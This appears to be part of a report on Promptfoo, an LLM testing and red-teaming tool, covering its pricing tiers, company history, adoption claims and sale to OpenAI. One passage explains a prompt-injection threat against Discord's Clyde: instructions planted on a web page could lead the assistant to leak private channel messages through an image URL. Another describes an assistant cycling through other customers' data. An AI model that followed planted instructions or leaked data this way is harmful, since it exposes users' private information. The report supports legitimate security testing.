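ModelAudit's engine works offline, while code scanning uses Promptfoo's servers. According to the November 2026 version of Promptfoo's *GitHub Action*, a full scan shares text files from the project as well as the proposed change. The setting `diffsOnly: true` limits sharing to the change. At the bank, this setting would keep the rest of the code private, but the scanner would no longer have access to the lookup function and could miss the danger in the refund tool.

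### The free tier

All the evaluation features are free, but Promptfoo limits red teaming because generating and grading attacks costs it money. In July 2025, its product comparison listed the free version's red teaming as limited but gave no figure. By September 2026, Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* set the limit at 10,000 probes a month.

For this limit, a probe is each request to the target during a scan, including each round of a `jailbreak` attack and each turn of a conversation. Calls to write attacks and grade replies don't count. The bank's scan in the earlier example could make up to 360 requests, so the limit would allow 27 full scans a month. That is plenty for a weekly check, but if the bank scanned every code change and made ten changes a day, it would reach the limit on the third day.

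In July 2026 the limit applied even to teams that used their own models, so they couldn't get unlimited scans by running everything locally. Teams that reached the limit got a warning or, in some cases, an error that blocked further use of Promptfoo's models.

### The paid product

Webster announced the paid version in *Promptfoo for Enterprise* on 21 August 2024 (Promptfoo, 2024). This version offered scheduled tests, alerts, a shared library of test cases and a way to track fixes. In October 2025, Promptfoo's *Frequently Asked Questions* described the free version as being for local testing and one-off scans, and the paid version as adding collaboration and continuous monitoring.

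Customers could use Promptfoo's cloud or install the product on their own systems. Promptfoo compared the versions as follows, both in July 2025 and in a later copy:

| | Free | Enterprise | Enterprise On-Prem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Developer's machine | Promptfoo's cloud | Customer's own systems |
| Red teaming | Limited | Included | Included |
| Team management and access roles | No | Yes | Yes |
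| Links to issue trackers and security monitoring | No | Yes | Yes |
| Network isolation | No | No | Yes |

The shared dashboard collects the findings from every scan. At the bank, a security analyst could filter them by severity and read the conversation behind each one. The analyst could also mark a finding as fixed, ignored or a false positive, though marking it as fixed doesn't test the repair.

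Access control lets an administrator set what each user can do. The bank could let its testers run scans and view the results, but allow only a team leader to change the targets. An audit log records logins and changes to users, teams and roles, while Promptfoo tracks scans separately.

In Webster's 2024 announcement, continuous monitoring meant running evaluations on a schedule and sending alerts about any problems. A free user can schedule the same tests with a CI system. The paid version adds the shared history, which shows whether the bank is fixing faults faster than new ones appear.

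There is less evidence about guardrails, which are filters that check or block messages while an application is in use. Sacra's *Promptfoo Becoming Runtime AI Control Plane*, a company report, describes guardrails that Promptfoo generates from red-team findings for a particular application, and a proxy that enforces rules on which tools an agent may use. Promptfoo's July 2025 product comparison doesn't list guardrails. The September 2026 one lists a central guardrail dashboard but doesn't explain how the filters work, so it is unclear how much of this customers could use in March 2026. A bank that bought such a filter should test it with new attacks, because the filter was built from the results of earlier ones.

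Promptfoo still receives data from users of the hosted version. In July 2025, a developer set up a scan in the web application, ran it from their own machine and uploaded the results to Promptfoo's cloud. The on-premises version can keep everything inside the customer's network, and by October 2026 Promptfoo said this version could run every plugin there. With it, the bank could use `bola` without sending its purpose description or its customers' balances to anyone else, but it would have to ask Promptfoo for a price.

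## The company and its reported adoption, 2023 to March 2026

### Discord and the first release

Before Promptfoo, Webster worked as an engineer at Google and built Asterank, an asteroid database that the mining start-up Planetary Resources bought in 2013. He also co-founded Zenysis, which made data software for governments facing health emergencies, according to AI Engineer. He joined Discord around 2020 and started the team that ran its platform for outside developers. He moved to language-model products around 2023.

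The best known of these was Clyde. In a conference talk, *Iterating on LLM apps at scale*, Webster (2024) said that making sure Clyde didn't give children dangerous instructions was harder than the models or the fine-tuning. Security, legal and safety concerns repeatedly blocked his team's launches, because the people responsible for those areas wanted to know in advance how large the risk was and the team had no good way to measure it.

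Discord offered Clyde to more than 200 million users, and Webster pointed out that a one-in-a-million failure would happen 200 times at that scale. His calculation counts one use of Clyde per user. AI Engineer notes that 200 million was the size of the rollout, not the number of people who used the assistant.

In *Why social engineering now works on machines*, Webster and Joel de la Garza, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which led the first investment in Promptfoo, discussed a different risk. Clyde could search the web, display images and read a channel's history, which might be private. These abilities gave it all three parts of what was later called the lethal trifecta. An attacker could plant instructions on a web page that Clyde was likely to find. If Clyde followed them, it could copy private messages into the web address of an image, and displaying the image would send the messages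 to the attacker's server.

Accounts of when Promptfoo began differ. *How Promptfoo is restoring trust and security in generative AI* (2025), a profile by Insight Partners, a later investor, says Webster had the idea in 2022 and worked on it alone for two years, "for fun on the side". Webster dates the work on Clyde to 2023, and Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on open-source projects, says the public code repository was created on 28 April 2023. He may have had private code before then. Either way, he ran the public project for about a year before D'Angelo joined him.

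The early tool reflected the way Webster's team tested Clyde. Discord wanted Clyde to sound casual, so the team checked whether each reply began with a lowercase letter, rather than using an LLM judge. Webster estimated that this did more than 80% of the job with 1% of the work. For web search, the team tested separately whether Clyde searched when it should and whether it summarised saved pages correctly. Webster wanted tests light enough for a developer to run dozens a day, even on an aeroplane.

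Outsiders also saw Promptfoo as a quality tool at first. Neither Willison (2023) nor Thoughtworks mentioned security when they described it in September 2023.

### From quality to security

Promptfoo added red teaming in 2024. About a year after the repository opened, Ecosyste.ms recorded a project description that covered prompts, models, retrieval and regressions but not attacks. In his 2024 talk, Webster, still appearing as a Discord engineer, called Promptfoo a library for evaluation and red teaming. He showed a report that sorted failures into categories such as legal risk and brand risk. By March 2025 the project description also included penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission.

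Webster founded the company the same year with D'Angelo, a longtime friend who had been vice-president of engineering and head of AI at Smile Identity, an identity-verification company. According to Promptfoo's *Securing the Future of AI*, D'Angelo had scaled machine-learning systems that served over 100 million people across hundreds of client companies.

The founders moved towards security largely because of Clyde. Webster told de la Garza that his team at Discord had spent most of its time on security, safety, policy and compliance. He reasoned that if a chat company had that much trouble, a bank or another regulated business would have more.

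Webster and Midha (2024), in *Democratizing Generative AI Red Teams*, argued that about five large AI laboratories could afford specialised red teams while everyone else was "left in the dark". Webster proposed open-source tools that any developer could use. Promptfoo only partly fits that proposal, since several of its stronger attacks came to depend on the company's servers.

De la Garza gave an example of a fault that companies feared. Andreessen Horowitz used a software supplier whose new assistant answered questions about investment data. The assistant refused when someone asked for another firm's report by name, but a request for "my report" made it cycle through the data of the supplier's other customers. This was the same `bola` problem as the bank's, and it occurred without a jailbreak. Webster said that companies asked him about this type of failure more than any other.

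Promptfoo also had a commercial reason to move into security. In his 2024 talk, Webster warned developers against elaborate evaluation products, especially cloud-based ones, and recommended small tests that run locally. A company would struggle to charge much for those. According to Summify's *Breaking AI to Fix It* (2025), a machine-written summary of a podcast interview, Webster argued that evaluation was becoming a commodity and that security was worth more to customers. A machine summary is weak evidence of his exact words, but the reasoning fits what the company did next. Security testing was also in demand. Webster told de la Garza that many companies built an agent and then found they couldn't get approval to release it without such tests.

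These explanations all come from Webster, his company or its investors, who had reason to present the change as foresight. But the dated descriptions of the project confirm that the evaluation tool came first and that the project included red teaming by the time the company was selling a product.

### Funding and staff

In July 2024 Promptfoo announced a $5 million seed round, a start-up's first substantial investment. Andreessen Horowitz led the round. Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, had worked with Webster on language models at Discord. Promptfoo also named several individual investors, including Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the online-shopping company Shopify, and Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's chief technology officer.

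A year later, on 29 July 2025, the company announced a further $18.4 million in funding in a press release, Insight Partners' *Promptfoo Raises $18.4 Million Series A to Build Definitive AI Security Stack* (2025). Insight Partners, a software investor, led the round, and Andreessen Horowitz took part again. Arghire's *Promptfoo Raises $18.4 Million for AI Security Platform* put the total raised at $23.4 million.

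The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, described their plans for the money in *Promptfoo Raises $18.4M Series A to Build the Definitive AI Security Stack*. They wanted every change to a model, prompt or tool to trigger evaluation and red teaming automatically. The software would then either block the change or release it with a signed safety report. The company had 23 people in engineering, sales and operations when it agreed to the sale in March 2026.

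Estimates of Promptfoo's value before the sale vary. SecurityWeek, using figures from the data company PitchBook, reported $86 million after the July 2025 round. CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* gave about $119 million. The companies didn't disclose the price OpenAI paid.

### The adoption figures

Promptfoo and its investors published the following figures. The Fortune 500 is *Fortune* magazine's annual list of the largest US companies by revenue.

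| Date | Reported by | Developers | Fortune 500 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Promptfoo | Over 25,000 engineers using it | No figure |
| 29 July 2025 | Insight Partners, in the company's press release | Over 100,000 using it | More than 30 had adopted it |
| July 2025 | Arghire, citing the company | More than 100,000 using it | Nearly 30 had adopted it |
| July 2025 | Webster and D'Angelo, opening of the post | Over 125,000 using it | More than 30 running the platform in production |
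| July 2025 | Webster and D'Angelo, later in the same post | Over 125,000 had downloaded it | More than 40 running it in production CI pipelines |
| October 2025 | Summify, summarising Webster | No figure | Over 10%, or more than 50 |
| December 2025 | Insight Partners | More than 200,000 served | Over 80 |
| 9 March 2026 | Webster and D'Angelo | More than 350,000 had used it, with 130,000 active each month | Teams at more than 25%, or more than 125, relying on it |

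None of these sources explains how the developers or companies were counted. OpenAI repeated the 25% figure in its announcement, also without giving a basis, but this adds little support for it because the number presumably came from Promptfoo.

The July 2025 figures are inconsistent. The press release and the founders' post appeared at about the same time, but their developer counts differ by 25,000, and the post gives two different counts of Fortune 500 companies. The company counts may differ because "our platform" meant the paid product, which 30 companies ran, while 40 ran either version in their CI systems. Neither the post nor the press release makes that distinction.

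The wording of an adoption claim matters as much as the number. If one of the bank's developers downloads Promptfoo, tries it for an afternoon and never opens it again, she counts as someone who has downloaded it, and probably as someone who has ever used it. If another team at the bank runs it in CI on every code change, that team is an active user. If the bank's security department buys a licence, the bank is also a customer. A company that counted "teams at" Fortune 500 firms could include the bank after any of these events, even the first. "In production" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the bank tests the assistant its customers use, or only that Promptfoo runs in the bank's main CI system while the assistant is still a prototype.

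The count of 130,000 monthly active users is the most informative of these figures because it excludes people who tried the tool once and left long ago. However, it is unclear how the company defined "active." If it counted installations instead of people, each fresh CI machine might have appeared as a new user. The count might also have missed developers who had turned off telemetry.

Growth seems to have sped up sharply just before the sale. Using the higher July figure, the claimed total rose by 75,000 in about four months between July and December 2025, then by 150,000 in about three months. If both the December and March totals are right, almost 50,000 people a month were trying Promptfoo for the first time, and one month's newcomers could account for more than a third of the 130,000 active users. But the December figure may have been out of date when Insight Partners published it, in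 which case growth was steadier than it looks.

On the day of the sale, The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* still gave the previous July's figures of 125,000 developers and 30-plus companies.

### What outsiders can check

Developers usually install Promptfoo from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages that counts downloads. In May 2025 Promptfoo's npm page showed 26,792 downloads a week, or about 116,000 a month. Two months later the company claimed between 100,000 and 125,000 developers in total. The two figures are compatible, but downloads don't measure the number of users. If the bank made ten code changes each working day and a fresh machine downloaded Promptfoo for each one, the bank would produce 50 downloads a week, and about 540 such teams could produce the whole weekly total. Other developers download the package once and use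 it for months, or install it through Homebrew or pip, which npm doesn't count. The downloads show regular use on a substantial scale, but they could come from a few thousand users or a hundred thousand. A count from March 2026 would be a better test of the monthly figure.

GitHub stars, which users give a project to bookmark it or show approval, are also public. Ecosyste.ms recorded 2,981 stars about a year after the repository opened and 5,756 on 8 March 2025. A copy of Promptfoo's *Authors* page from before the sale has an unlabelled "9k" in its header, which is probably the star count. If so, stars roughly tripled over a period when the claimed number of developers grew several times faster. This doesn't support the claim, but it doesn't disprove it either, since most people who use a tool at work never star it. A later copy of the project's description shows 20,700 stars, but it dates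 from after the deal, when the publicity would have attracted many people.

The Next Web counted more than 248 contributors to Promptfoo in March 2026, so many people beyond the company's 23 employees had worked on the project. Contributing code takes more effort than starring a repository, but contributors are a tiny share of any tool's users, and some only correct a spelling mistake.

Statements that named users make themselves are stronger evidence than any of these counts. In 2024 Promptfoo named Shopify, Amazon and Anthropic as companies whose engineers used the tool. Shopify's chief executive was an investor, and Discord, the best-documented early user, was Webster's employer. Promptfoo's *Press Center* points to a September 2024 post in which the AI team at Semgrep, a code-security company, explained why it had adopted Promptfoo. Other evidence also comes from outside the company.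 Defra published guidance for its developers on calling Promptfoo from code, and Microsoft's GenAIScript included Promptfoo scans. These cases establish that serious organisations used the tool, but they are far too few to test a claim about 125 of the largest US companies.

The Press Center also lists teaching material from AI companies:

| Publisher | Year | Material |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | An hour-long session on testing prompts |
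| Anthropic | 2024 | A nine-lesson course on evaluating prompts |
| IBM | 2024 | A hands-on project on choosing a model |
| Amazon Web Services | 2025 | A workshop on evaluating applications |

OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other, and both chose to teach Promptfoo in courses more than a year before the sale, which is good evidence of the tool's standing among developers. It is weaker evidence about how those companies test their own models, because a laboratory can teach customers a convenient tool and use something else internally. Promptfoo also says that it developed the courses in partnership with the publishers, so they aren't fully independent endorsements. In July 2025 the founders wrote that model laboratories tested their models with Promptfoo before release, but didn't name the laboratories.

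Thoughtworks, which had no reported stake in the company, rated Promptfoo twice in its *Technology Radar*, a regular guide to software tools. It placed Promptfoo in "Assess", for tools worth investigating, in September 2023 and moved it up to "Trial", for tools worth using on a real project, in November 2026. "Trial" is one level below its strongest recommendation. By then its consultants used Promptfoo to check agents' tool calls and to block faulty changes in CI. They had also red-teamed a production assistant that had safety rules specific to its field, and they reported that Promptfoo can test whether guardrails hold.

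This is the most useful independent account of the tool in professional use, because Thoughtworks describes a job it did itself. However, Thoughtworks gives no figures for faults found, hours saved or false alarms. The ratings are also limited evidence about the company that OpenAI bought, because the 2023 one came before Promptfoo added red teaming and the 2026 one came eight months after the deal.

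### The sale to OpenAI

On 9 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it had agreed to buy Promptfoo. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed. OpenAI wanted the technology for Frontier, a platform it had launched the month before for companies to build and run agents that work inside their own systems. It planned to add automated red teaming, tests within the development process, and records that companies could show to auditors and regulators. Agents with access to customer databases and internal tools can do more damage than a chatbot, so OpenAI had a clear reason to want such tests before large companies would trust the platform.

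Webster and D'Angelo promised that Promptfoo would keep supporting "a diverse range of providers and models". D'Angelo, posting as dangelosaurus on the programmers' forum Hacker News, added that the code would stay public under the same licence and that the team would continue reviewing outside contributions. Another user replied that deeper integration with OpenAI's models could leave teams that build on Claude, Gemini or local models without an independent testing tool.

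The sale raises a concern for the bank, which uses Promptfoo to choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic, because one of those competitors now owns the tool. Even if OpenAI rigs nothing, support for a rival's new model could arrive late, or the default settings could suit OpenAI's models better. Some bias towards OpenAI's models existed before the sale, since the usual default judge in 2025 was an OpenAI model and judges tend to favour their own outputs. The sale also changed who receives the data, because a default scan of an assistant built on Claude now sends the assistant's replies to one of Anthropic's competitors.

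Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* argues that the problem is trust more than compatibility. Promptfoo still worked with other providers, but a company that uses models from several suppliers might prefer a security firm that none of them owns. The open-source code partly addresses this concern, because anyone can read how Promptfoo calculates a score, choose a different judge, or continue the project from an existing copy if OpenAI neglects it. But outsiders can't inspect the hosted service that writes many of the attacks, so they would struggle to tell if those attacks became weaker against OpenAI's models. There is no evidence that this has happened.

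Both companies announced that the deal still had to meet the usual closing conditions, and neither seems to have published a completion date. The closest evidence of one is a notice dated 16 March 2026 in Promptfoo's project description that the company "has joined OpenAI". The deal had certainly closed by November, when Thoughtworks described Promptfoo as owned by OpenAI.

OpenAI has since made Promptfoo the recommended replacement for Evals, its own hosted service for testing prompts and models. In June 2026 it said it was winding down Evals and published a guide to rebuilding those tests in Promptfoo (OpenAI, 2026). Its *Deprecations* page set the shutdown for 30 November. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) warned that a team still relying on Evals might not notice the shutdown, because a release system can report that a test passed when it never ran.

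The promises about openness had been kept up to that point. In November 2026 Thoughtworks still described Promptfoo as MIT-licensed and not tied to any one model. By December the tool used a Claude model as the default judge for developers who had only an Anthropic key.
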